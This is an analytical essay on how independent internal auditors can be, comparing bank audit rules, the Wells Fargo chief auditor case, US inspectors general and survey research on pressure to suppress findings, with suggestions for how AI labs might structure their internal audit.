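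Outsiders can check some of this. The charter should be public, and the audit committee should disclose in the annual report whether it is satisfied that internal audit has appropriate resources. A committee that accepted the 30% cut would have to defend it to shareholders or admit that internal audit was underfunded. The Chartered IIA also expects chief audit executives to report on how the organisation has applied the code, and outside assessors to use the code as a benchmark. But a company that isn't supervised by a financial regulator can probably ignore the code with little consequence.

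The table compares the four sets of rules. The Federal Reserve column refers to SR 13-1.

| Matter | IIA Standards | Basel Committee | Federal Reserve | Chartered IIA code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board authorizes it | Bank informs the supervisor | Audit committee approves it | Audit committee chair decides |
| Removal | Board authorizes it | Bank informs the supervisor of the circumstances | No specific rule | Audit committee chair decides |
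| Appraisal | Senior management, with the board's input | Board reviews the function's performance | Audit committee approves it | Audit committee chair, considering the chief executive's views |
| Pay | Senior management, with the board's input | Independent of the business lines and second-line functions under audit | Audit committee approves it | Audit committee chair recommends it to the remuneration committee |
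| Budget | Board approves it | Audit committee approves it; approving the plan implies an appropriate budget | Audit committee approves it | Audit committee approves it and reports publicly on resources |
| Administrative line | Chief executive preferred | No specific rule | Chief executive preferred; otherwise the committee documents its reasons | Chief executive in financial firms; elsewhere another senior manager if the chair agrees |

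### The case against Wells Fargo's chief auditor

For years, until 2016, sales staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. According to Banking Dive, the OCC found that the bank's incentive programme encouraged this. In January 2020 the OCC brought civil charges against several former executives, including the chief auditor, David Julian.

On 14 January 2025 the OCC (2025) announced decisions against Julian, audit director Paul McLinko and former risk executive Claudia Russ Anderson. It fined Julian $7 million on the grounds that he had failed to plan and manage audits that would detect and document the misconduct, to escalate it adequately, and to take risk events into account when recommending incentive pay.

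The case is a useful test of the stricter rules because they were already in place by 2016, when the interagency statement was 13 years old, SR 13-1 was three and the heightened standards were two. Yet the OCC's grounds concern what Julian failed to do in his position and don't include interference by executives. Although rules on reporting lines can make it harder for a chief executive to suppress findings, they don't ensure that an auditor looks for problems.

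The OCC's own examinations had limits too. According to Banking Dive, the OCC concluded that Russ Anderson gave its examiners false, incomplete or misleading information in 2015. Direct contact between supervisors and auditors ought to help in such a case, since an auditor with good evidence could have contradicted her. But if the OCC is right about Julian, his auditors had not done the work needed to produce that evidence.

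Julian defends himself in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, saying that he made one of his 2018 statements with the benefit of hindsight. The point is fair in general, since auditors choose among hundreds of risks and the one that becomes a scandal looks more obvious afterwards. But supervisors usually have to judge auditors after the event, because a missed finding comes to light only when something else exposes the problem.

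Julian's account of his departure is also relevant to the reporting line. He spent roughly a year on paid leave, which he says was because the bank's leaders saw him as part of the solution. He says Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, then decided Julian should retire. Wells Fargo declined to comment. If this is accurate, the push to remove a chief auditor came from the chief executive, even at a closely supervised bank. The audit committee may well have agreed, and there were good reasons to want a new auditor after a scandal of this size.

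Julian and McLinko appealed to a federal court. On 25 April 2025 the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000, one-seventieth of his original penalty, and with McLinko for $50,000. The settlements also require both auditors to keep their audits at any future bank independent or objective, according to RegReport's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025). The OCC's penalties against former Wells Fargo executives came to more than $43 million, including $17.5 million from the former chief executive.

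In its announcement, the OCC did not explain the reduction, and agencies settle cases for many reasons. The case gives other chief audit executives some reason to fear supervisors, who may pursue them personally for doing too little and put them through long litigation, which took five years here. But it ended nine years after the misconduct did, with a fine that a senior banker could pay without much trouble. An auditor deciding now whether to confront the chief executive probably has more to fear from the chief executive than from a supervisor.

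### US supervisors rely on internal audit more and criticise less

Since late 2025, US agencies have moved away from close supervision. In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*, a summary by the law firm Orrick. The OCC argues that the change would reduce the regulatory burden. It also asked in its consultation whether to remove or adjust any of internal audit's responsibilities, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The OCC does not seem to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. The 2003 statement on internal audit would still apply to the other 30 banks.

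When Federal Reserve examiners find a serious deficiency at a bank, they issue a formal criticism called a matter requiring attention, and the bank has to fix the problem. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop repeating the bank's own checks of the fix and to rely on internal audit wherever it had a satisfactory rating. Guynn and Williams (2026), who run the Federal Reserve's supervision division, revised this instruction in April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. They kept the reliance on internal audit but told examiners to assess the auditors' work before accepting it. Once the bank has fixed the deficiency, examiners should close the matter promptly, without testing whether the fix lasts.

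Under the old system, supervisors did take too long to close findings. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that they were closing them several months after banks had submitted their evidence, mainly because staff waited for the next annual review (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026).

Guynn and Williams also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention over a threat to a bank's soundness only if the deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create a significant probability of it if left uncorrected. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, finalised similar rules. These direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*) and away from process and documentation (Law360, *OCC,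 FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*).

Such a test is hard to apply to internal audit's independence. If an audit committee never meets its chief audit executive in private, the process is flawed, but nobody can estimate what the flaw will cost the bank. A Federal Reserve examiner could probably issue only a nonbinding observation. So examiners rely on internal auditors more than before but have less power to require the conditions that make those auditors reliable. They can still judge the whole audit function ineffective and go back to testing the bank's fixes themselves, which gives banks some reason to keep standards up.

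Under one of the new principles, examiners will normally make an observation instead of a formal criticism if a bank finds a deficiency itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair. This may strengthen internal audit, because executives benefit when their own auditors find a problem first.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for banks and supervisors in the EU, is adding requirements. In August 2025 it opened a consultation on revised internal governance guidelines. According to *Guidelines on internal governance*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the revision extends the risk management framework to environmental, social and technology risks. It also requires institutions to document their governance arrangements clearly and tell supervisors about significant changes in good time. Moving internal audit under a different executive would presumably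 count as such a change.

### Cost, box-ticking and auditors who serve the regulator

Critics of detailed rules argue that companies differ too much for a single template. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) describes the OCC's proposal as freeing most large institutions to choose the risk governance framework that suits them best. Detailed rules also cost money, and they can encourage auditors to check that documents exist without asking whether the controls work. If examiners treat a function that departs from their guidance as ineffective, the chief audit executive has a strong incentive to produce the paperwork they look for. The Chartered IIA warns auditors against a "tick box" approach that ignores outcomes.

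This objection is much stronger against some of the rules than others. SR 13-1 covers training hours, written risk assessments, working papers and audit frequency, all of which take staff time. The rules on who hires, appraises and pays the chief audit executive require a few decisions a year from directors who already meet regularly. A supervisor could keep these rules and drop most of the ones that take staff time, and the UK code comes fairly close to this.

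The more troubling objection is that supervision can turn internal auditors into assistants of the regulator. The Basel Committee wants audit plans to cover matters of regulatory interest, which leaves less time for the board's other concerns. Managers may also tell auditors less if they expect the supervisor to hear it. The Federal Reserve's new policy makes this worse, because the regulator now relies partly on an auditor's confirmation to close a case. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports warnings from risk managers that the US is substituting auditors for supervisors and could compromise the auditors' independence. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) expects tension when auditors and examiners disagree about whether a problem has been fixed.

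Executives usually want a formal criticism closed as soon as possible. Previously, an auditor who passed a weak fix could expect an examiner to test it again. Now the examiner may only review the auditor's work, so executives have more to gain by pressing the auditor to pass a weak fix.

Supporters of stricter rules can reply that this is a reason to give auditors more protection, because the public has an interest in who sets an auditor's bonus if that auditor's judgement can end a regulator's case. The Basel Committee also tries to keep supervision and internal audit separate. It says that supervisors should remain able to challenge the auditors' work, whatever they think of the internal audit function, and that an audit committee should not conclude that internal audit is sound merely because the supervisor has found no weaknesses. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over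 AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their new limits on examiners' criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

AI developers could adopt part of this approach without waiting for a regulator. A lab's board could decide that the audit committee's chair will appoint the chief audit executive and recommend their pay, and that the annual report will state whether internal audit has enough money. But the board could not create a supervisor with the power to question a departing chief audit executive and order the board to correct problems.

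## The case for a reporting line outside the organisation, as inspectors general have

Bank supervisors can question a chief audit executive, but the chief audit executive still works for the bank's board. Supporters of an outside reporting line think this relies too heavily on the directors, who chose the chief executive, approved the strategy and may be sued if either turns out badly. An audit committee that accepts a budget cut after an embarrassing finding may be acting within the IIA's rules. Supporters propose a second reporting line to a body outside the organisation, backed by law so that neither management nor the board can cut it off.

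For decades, US federal agencies have had inspectors general, who head audits and investigations inside an agency and report both to its head and to Congress. There are 70 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. They have more power than a company's internal auditors, since they can subpoena documents and investigate individuals, but much of their work is the same kind of auditing.

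The modern inspector general system grew out of failures at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators in the 1970s found widespread mismanagement and weaknesses in the units that were supposed to detect it. A House committee wanted those units under one official who answered directly to the secretary and ran no programmes. Congress created that post in 1976, and the Inspector General Act established 12 more two years later. The Senate committee behind the Act said the model removed "the inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. The same reasoning applies to auditors who report to a company's directors if those directors approved the decision under audit.

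### How the Inspector General Act works

An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head, who can delegate that supervision only to the officer next in rank. No other officer, including the finance chief, may supervise them. But under the Act's text on GovInfo, neither the head nor the deputy may "prevent or prohibit" an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Inspectors general also hire their own staff.

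The Inspector General Act lets the heads of certain departments block an audit for reasons such as national security. The secretary of defense, for instance, can stop one that requires access to sensitive operational plans, but must then give congressional committees the reasons. The heads of the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments have similar powers. AI developers would probably ask for such an exception to protect their models, and requiring them to explain its use to outsiders would make it harder to abuse.

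Twice a year, the inspector general sends the agency's head a report that covers the office's work and the recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head has 30 days to pass it to Congress and can add comments but not change the text. The report becomes public within another 60 days. Most inspectors general must also post individual audit reports on their websites within three days of giving the agency the final version.

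An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency's head immediately, rather than wait for the next report. The head must then send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven calendar days. Officials call this a seven-day letter. An inspector general might send one after discovering that a benefits agency has been paying thousands of people who don't exist, and that senior officials knew. Much of the letter's effect probably comes from the threat of it, because an agency head who knows that one is coming has a good reason to act before it arrives.

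The budget rules also rely on disclosure. The inspector general estimates what the office needs, the agency's head can ask the president for less, and the president can ask Congress for less again. But the president's budget must include the original figure and any comment from the inspector general that the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, so Congress can see who wanted the cut. After an investigation, a congressional committee questioned whether presidents consistently follow this rule.

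Congress has strengthened the Act several times. In 1988 it extended the system to smaller bodies and gave the inspectors general of the larger agencies separate appropriations, which makes it harder for an agency to spend that money on something else. In 2008 it added the budget disclosures and a requirement to notify Congress before removing an inspector general. It also created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains staff, arranges for inspectors general to review each other's offices and examines complaints against its members. In 2016 Congress widened inspectors general's access to agency records.

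The 2022 amendments dealt mainly with removal. Before removing an inspector general, the president must now give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress also restricted the president's ability to get around this rule by putting an inspector general on leave or by filling a vacancy with a temporary head from outside the inspectors general's offices.

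However, the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* points out that the Act does not appear to limit a president's reasons for removing an inspector general. A president who gives notice and writes "I have lost confidence in this person", with some detail, may well have complied. The Act gives Congress a month to ask questions but relies on Congress to use it.

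### Inspectors general appointed by a board

The president appoints 35 of the inspectors general, including those of all the Cabinet departments, and the Senate confirms them. The other 35 are appointed by the head of the body they audit, often a board or commission. Amtrak, the national passenger rail company, has an inspector general of this type, according to *Inspectors General* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

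These inspectors general are the closest equivalents to a company's chief audit executive, because the heads of the organisations they audit appoint them. The Inspector General Act gives them two protections that the IIA's Standards lack. A board can remove one only with the written agreement of a two-thirds majority, and it must notify Congress, as the president must. The Postal Service's inspector general has even more protection, and can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission agree.

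| Matter | Inspector general appointed by the president | Inspector general appointed by an agency's board | Chief audit executive under the IIA Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | Board | Senior management, if the board authorizes it |
| Who removes | President | Two-thirds of the board, in writing | The board authorizes it |
| Notice of removal to outsiders | Congress, 30 days ahead, with reasons | Congress, 30 days ahead, with reasons | None |
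| Budget | Separate appropriation; Congress sees the original request | Part of the agency's appropriation; Congress sees the original request | Board approves it |
| Regular reports | Agency head, Congress and the public | Agency head, Congress and the public | Board and senior management |
| Serious problems | Agency head, then Congress within seven days | Agency head, then Congress within seven days | Board and senior management |

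### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or case-specific reasons. The agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings.

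Eight of the inspectors general fired by President Trump sued in February 2025. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had broken the law, writing "That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm, which an injunction requires. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them 30 days later. She held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

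This is a serious weakness in any protection that consists of notice. The 30 days' notice exists so that Congress can find out why an auditor is leaving before they have left. The court treated the missing notice as a month of lost work for one employee, which money could adequately remedy.

Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not settle whether the president may directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. The consequences for inspectors general are unclear, but a rule that presidents may remove them only for cause, an obvious way to strengthen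 the Act, now looks legally doubtful. In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which would decide the remaining claims without a trial. The plaintiffs had asked for back pay as well as their jobs. As of late July the docket listed no appeal.

The administration also put pressure on the inspectors general's council. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's funds, which shut the council down for more than a month. Oversight.gov, which collects inspectors general's reports, went offline, along with the websites the council hosted for several offices and pages where the public could report fraud. Mike Ware, one of the dismissed inspectors general, told CBS News that nearly 30 offices relied on the council for their sites. Senators Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley wrote to the budget office, which released money in November.

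Congress's response has been mixed. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, found that Congress has on average declined to make the cuts to inspectors general's funding that the administration requested. The group's *Weakening the watchdogs* reported that the latest request would cut funding for the Cabinet departments' offices by an average of 12% from 2024 levels. The House, however, has been advancing a bill to abolish the council and move some of its work to the budget office, according to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

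Critics of the outside line can fairly say that it failed when it was most needed. Supporters can also fairly reply that a line to the agency head alone would have done no better, and that the Act at least gave the dismissed inspectors general grounds to sue. When they did, a judge called their removal unlawful but didn't reverse it.

### What happens to the work

Researchers have looked for effects on inspectors general's work in several ways, none of them conclusive. GAO surveyed inspectors general in 2017, when long vacancies were common. Of the 64 offices it covered, 53 had lacked a permanent head at some point in the previous ten fiscal years, some for several years in total. Acting heads ran these offices during the vacancies, and many hoped the officials they were auditing would give them the permanent job.

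GAO surveyed permanent inspectors general, nine acting ones and a random sample of staff who had worked under an acting head for more than a year. At least eight of the nine acting heads said their status had no effect on how the office planned and carried out its work. Among staff, 8% to 24% saw a negative effect on that work, depending on the question, and 6% to 13% saw a positive one, while 36% thought morale had suffered. Of the 49 permanent inspectors general who answered, 30 said acting heads were not inherently less independent and 13 said they were. When asked about appearances, however, 30 said acting heads looked less independent and 13 said they did not.

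These opinions come from people with an interest in the answer, and an acting inspector general who had softened a report would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. One permanent inspector general suggested that agency heads can delay filling the post because they have more control over an acting inspector general who wants it, a concern that is relevant to companies too.

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* compared the output of 54 offices over ten and a half years. It found that offices with Senate-confirmed inspectors general were more productive than those whose heads were appointed by the agency. This fits the theory that distance from the agency helps. But the offices reported their own output, and Senate-confirmed inspectors general generally work in larger agencies, where there is more to find. An office can also publish many reports while avoiding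 awkward subjects.

Other researchers measured how politicised each agency was and compared this with its inspector general's return on investment. Brookings' *political appointees harm the integrity and efficiency of government* reports that returns were lower at more politicised agencies, especially where the inspector general's office was short of staff. If the relationship is causal, an auditor who reports to Congress still depends a good deal on the agency's managers.

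In 2025, the president dismissed 11 of the 13 inspectors general who led the offices at Cabinet departments, which allows an imperfect before-and-after comparison. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued an average of 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Audit reports fell by 66% at the Department of Education, though two departments issued more than before.

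Not all of this can be attributed to the removals. The average office had also lost 19% of its staff since December 2024, and the three that lost the most staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, had the steepest falls in investigative reports, at between 54% and 59%. A 43-day government shutdown took up part of the same half-year. The offices lost staff even though Congress had refused to cut their funding.

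Counts of reports also don't show changes in their content. NOTUS interviewed staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary. Two of them said that Mason stopped issuing public early warnings about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that the warnings distracted senior staff. Drafts that NOTUS obtained show that she removed a report's sections on the loss of primary care doctors. Mason confirmed that she had ended the warnings, which she said were burdensome and had little impact. She told staff that the deleted material was outside the report's scope. She says that her office remains independent and that she makes the final decisions.

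Whoever is right about her motives, the case exposes a gap in the Act. An agency's head may not alter the inspector general's reports to Congress, but that rule protects only what the inspector general chooses to write. The acting inspector general at the Department of Housing told staff that Congress had meant the role to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". An inspector general who believes that can send Congress every report on time and unaltered while telling it little.

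### What a company could copy

A company could adopt several of these rules without any outside body. Its board could require a two-thirds majority to remove the chief audit executive and name a deputy who takes over automatically if the post falls vacant. It could require the chief executive to forward any serious finding, unaltered, to every director within seven days. The audit committee could also ask to see the auditors' original budget request next to management's figure. These measures cost very little and help protect internal audit from executives. The two-thirds rule also helps protect it from a narrow majority of directors, but none of the measures helps if the whole board doesn't want to know what the auditors find.

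An outside reporting line needs somebody outside the company to receive the reports, and a company has no legislature to do this. Congress can withhold an agency's funding, summon its head to a hearing and change the law under which it operates. Shareholders can replace directors, but they usually lack the time and access to follow up an audit. If a company has thousands of shareholders, reporting to them also makes the findings public.

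Confidentiality makes outside reporting harder for companies than for most agencies. An inspector general's report on a job training scheme can be published. An internal audit of how an AI lab protects its models could help someone steal them, and one on product plans would help competitors. The outside body would therefore have to receive reports privately and keep them secure. Even then, the company might lose legal privilege over a document it had shared, which would allow people suing the company to obtain it.

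Some directors would also object that giving a damaging report to an outsider breaches their duties to the company. This objection is strong if the board has to decide case by case, with a lawyer advising silence. It is much weaker if a law requires the disclosure, or if the company committed to it by contract before anything went wrong. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing, but a chief audit executive who routinely sends internal findings to outsiders needs explicit permission.

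As with bank supervisors, an outside line may make managers less willing to talk. Congress recognised in 1978 that having inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress would create tension, but thought the potential advantages far outweighed the risks. NOTUS reports that the Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025. A company's auditors would find such refusals harder to overcome because they have no subpoena power.

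A company could protect its chief audit executive better than the government protects an inspector general in one respect, by agreeing to dismiss them only for cause. *Slaughter* would not prevent this, because it rests on the president's constitutional control of the executive branch, which has no counterpart in a company. But courts tend to award money to wrongly dismissed employees and seldom reinstate them, and a company can cut off an employee's access to the building within minutes. A contract that let the chief audit executive deliver any unfinished findings to the outside body after being dismissed would reduce what the company gains from dismissing them quickly.

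### Who could play Congress's part for an AI lab

A regulator is the most obvious outside recipient for internal audit's reports. It could employ people who understand the reports, keep the reports confidential and order the lab to fix the problems they describe. A legislature would have to create a regulator with those powers or give them to an existing agency, and the regulator would need enough staff to read what it received. The lab's internal auditors could also become the regulator's assistants, a danger bank auditors already face. A narrow duty would reduce that danger. The lab could be required to pass on serious safety findings within seven days and to give notice before removing the chief audit executive, while ordinary audit reports stayed with the board.

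In the US, state attorneys general already have legal powers to supervise charities, and these could cover a lab controlled by a nonprofit. But an attorney general's office is staffed mainly by lawyers who bring cases, so it would struggle to judge whether a lab had skipped an important safety test. Managers would also treat every finding as possible evidence against them. The office seems better suited to being notified when a chief audit executive is removed, which should be rare and requires no technical knowledge to handle.

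A trust whose trustees hold some power over the company for a stated purpose could start work without new legislation. The trustees could sign confidentiality agreements and hire technical advisers. If they can also appoint or dismiss directors, they have a sanction that a board will take seriously. But the company's founders and investors wrote the documents that give the trust its powers, and may be able to amend them. Trustees who rely on the company for information and money are also only partly outside it.

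Any of the three could be as passive as Congress has sometimes been. A lab could guard against this by sending the same notice to two of them, such as a trust and a regulator, so that one could act if the other did nothing. It could also set a deadline for the recipient to reply in writing, which the Inspector General Act does not require of Congress. Whoever receives the reports should have funding that the lab cannot cut off. The White House closed the inspectors general's council for over a month by withholding its funding, while the law that created the council remained unchanged.

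## The case that an employed auditor cannot be independent

A chief audit executive may spend a few hours each quarter with the audit committee. For the rest of the year they work among managers, who hold the files they need, influence their pay and may offer them their next job. Sceptics conclude that the functional line to the board is a formality and that the auditor in practice answers to management through the administrative line. If they are right, giving the committee more formal powers will achieve less than supporters of stricter rules expect.

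### Who the auditor really works for

For *A critical analysis of the independence of the internal audit function*, Christopher, Sarens and Leung (2009) sent questionnaires to Australian chief audit executives and compared the answers with earlier research and best-practice guidelines. They looked for threats to independence and scored them together, since several small threats may add up to a large one.

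One threat they found was the use of internal audit as a stepping stone to other jobs. An auditor who hopes to join the finance department in two years has a reason not to annoy the finance chief now. Companies often like this arrangement. *L'audit interne* (Roussy, 2025), a Quebec accounting professor's brief for a public inquiry, lists training future senior managers among internal audit's contributions to governance.

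Christopher and colleagues also counted it as a threat if the chief executive or finance chief approved the audit budget and contributed to the audit plan, or if the audit committee did not have sole responsibility for appointing, dismissing and evaluating the chief audit executive. By this measure, even a company that follows the IIA's 2024 Standards has some threats to independence, since management contributes to the plan and evaluates the chief audit executive. But the researchers scored the auditors' circumstances, so a company with a bad score may still have an honest auditor.

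Boards more often have the final say over appointing a chief audit executive than over evaluating one. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports on a 2015 global survey of internal auditors by the IIA's research foundation. Among chief audit executives, 65% said the board or a committee made the final decision on their appointment, but only 49% said it was ultimately responsible for evaluating them. In North America, 61% said management evaluated them. An audit executive in Zimbabwe told Rittenberg that, in his experience, management usually writes the evaluation and the audit committee usually accepts it. A separate survey by the consultancy Protiviti and the IIA, covered in *Australian corporates fail test of auditor independence*, found that the finance chief could dismiss internal auditors in 15% of cases, and 23% of respondents said the finance chief set internal audit's scope and budget.

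Directors also depend on others to tell them what is going on. Roussy points out that the IIA's Standards can give the impression that a chief executive has little authority over internal audit, but says that practice is quite different. The chief executive is there every day, while some committees see the auditors only a few times a year, near the end of the agenda. Auditors soon regard such a committee as the "false boss". The committee also gets much of its information about internal audit from the chief audit executive, who wants to make a good impression. Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, interviewed chief audit executives and experienced auditors about the techniques they use to make that impression in their annual report to the committee.

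AI labs may have an additional problem if they pay their auditors partly in shares. An auditor whose finding delays a profitable model could then lose money, even if the audit committee sets their salary and no executive pressures them.

### Orders to change a finding

The best-known evidence of pressure comes from *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015) by Rittenberg and Patricia Miller, the former IIA chair who later criticised the draft Standards. They surveyed about 500 North American chief audit executives, interviewed heads of audit around the world and ran focus groups. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' summary, *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), nearly 55% of those surveyed said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been ordered to stay out of a high-risk area.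 Nearly 32% said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, told the Journal of Accountancy that he would not call such pressure commonplace, but that it was "not that uncommon, either".

The global survey found less pressure on auditors to change their findings than Rittenberg and Miller had. Of the 10,055 auditors who responded to the question, 23% said they had been directed at some point in their career to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 65% said this had never happened, and 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives the figure was 29%, about half of what the earlier survey had found. Rittenberg says the global survey corroborates the earlier one, but this overstates the agreement. The global question was narrower, since the finding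 had to be valid and the change significant, and a survey about politics probably attracts people who have experienced such pressure. Rittenberg also adds the people who preferred not to answer to those who reported pressure, which brings the total to about a third. Some of them were probably afraid to answer, but others may just have disliked the question.

In the survey, 38% of chief audit executives who had experienced this pressure named the chief executive as a source, compared with 25% who named operations managers and 24% who named the finance chief. This may partly reflect how many chief audit executives already report to the chief executive, but it suggests that moving the administrative reporting line from the finance chief to the chief executive, as the IIA prefers, won't remove the pressure. Respondents also named the bodies that are supposed to protect the auditor, with 12% naming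 the board and 6% the audit committee.

Junior auditors most often named their own department as the source of pressure, at 44%. A sceptic would say that the chief executive pressures the chief audit executive, who then pressures the staff. Rittenberg suggests more innocent reasons, such as inexperienced auditors raising immaterial points or writing poor drafts. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably apply.

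The survey also asked auditors what had happened to them or their team after they resisted pressure. A third reported being excluded from meetings and 18% reported losing opportunities, while only 4% reported budget cuts, 1% a demotion and 1% a pay cut. This supports the sceptics, because the board's control under the IIA's rules is strongest over budgets and dismissal, and it is hard for a committee to notice when its auditor is left out of meetings. But formal punishments may be rare partly because those rules work. Auditors who lost their jobs may also have left the profession and never seen the questionnaire.

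A bigger limitation of these surveys is that the headline figures show how many auditors had ever received an improper order, perhaps once in a 25-year career, not how many obeyed. An auditor who refused and reported the finding anyway counts the same as one who deleted it. Some orders may also have come from managers who sincerely thought the auditor had the facts wrong.

Later surveys used different questions, so they don't show whether pressure has grown worldwide. *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports that 14% of respondents at an Australian IIA conference said they had suffered sanctions, from bullying by peers to dismissal, for an unfavourable report. In South Africa, where the IIA's local institute has repeated its questions, conditions seem to have improved. According to ITWeb's *Protect internal auditors now* (2025), 11% of internal auditors reported retaliation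 or intimidation in 2024, down from 24% in 2021, and 8% said their function did not operate independently, down from 12%. Yet 56% would report unethical behaviour only if they could stay anonymous. The institute published these figures without the number of respondents.

Retaliation may also be getting easier to disguise in North America. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* (2026) found that the share of internal audit functions reporting budget cuts rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Most of these cuts were probably unrelated to audit findings, so a retaliatory one would be hard to spot.

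### Auditors who protect their managers

Surveys of pressure on auditors are based on the assumption that auditors want to report problems and managers interfere, but some auditors may leave problems out of their reports without being told to.

*Internal auditors' roles* (Roussy, 2013) draws on 42 in-depth interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They described themselves as helpers of the organisation and protectors of its top manager, and said that protecting the manager included acting as a shield and keeping secrets. They believed they should put the manager before the audit committee, even at the committee's expense. Roussy concluded that internal audit was not the watchdog regulators expect.

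Roussy's study is harder for the IIA to answer than the surveys are. A board can stop a chief executive from firing the chief audit executive, but this achieves little if the chief audit executive thinks their job is to protect the chief executive. The auditors in the study didn't regard this as a failure. They had developed their own idea of "grey independence", which let them see themselves as independent enough while serving the top manager.

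In her 2025 brief, Roussy describes a related habit that the researcher Vaughan Radcliffe found among public-sector auditors in Canada, who learned "what not to know". These auditors avoid politically sensitive facts, sometimes without realising it, by choosing other audits and asking other questions. Suppose the chief audit executive of an AI lab senses that the chief executive doesn't want anyone to ask whether staff rushed a safety test. The auditors could spend the year on cloud computing bills, find real overcharges and report them accurately to the committee. If asked in a survey whether anyone had ever told them to suppress a finding, they would truthfully say no. A low rate of reported pressure could therefore mean either that auditors are independent or that they avoid sensitive subjects.

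Interviews are good at revealing this sort of reasoning, which a multiple-choice question would miss. The answers are also fairly credible, since the auditors were admitting to something that their profession's standards discourage. But 42 interviews in one province's public sector can't show how common the attitude is elsewhere. A Quebec official protecting a deputy minister from a political scandal is in a different position from an auditor at a listed company, whose directors may face lawsuits. Roussy also recorded only what auditors said about their role. Finding out whether they left things out of their reports would require comparing the reports with the evidence behind them.

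Roussy disagrees with the sceptics' conclusion. She told the inquiry that internal auditors will never be as independent as external ones, and that this is "very good" because in return they know the organisation in detail. She wants stronger audit committees, with members who understand internal audit and meet the auditors without management at every meeting. She thinks the quality of internal audit depends most on the quality of the committee.

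### The complaint that auditors keep too much distance

Other critics think internal auditors are already too independent to do their job well. If managers see auditors as the board's police, they argue, managers will answer only the questions they are asked. These critics want auditors to be primarily advisers who help managers fix a process before it fails.

Many audit committees seem to like the idea of internal audit acting as an adviser. Tapestry Networks (2026), which convenes directors for private discussions, held four meetings of audit committee chairs from large US public companies in autumn 2025. It reported that internal audit had shifted towards advising the business and helping it improve its operations, though assurance remained fundamental to the role.

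The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* suggests that keeping internal audit at a distance from other functions has drawbacks. In a survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in late 2025, 24% said that internal audit's independence, or the perception of it, had limited communication between functions in their organisation. It was also blamed by 21% for poor alignment between departments, and by 17% for inconsistent or inadequate information reaching senior leaders or the board. But 51% saw no significant effect on efficiency. These are opinions about a cause that is hard to isolate, since departments also communicate poorly in companies without internal auditors.

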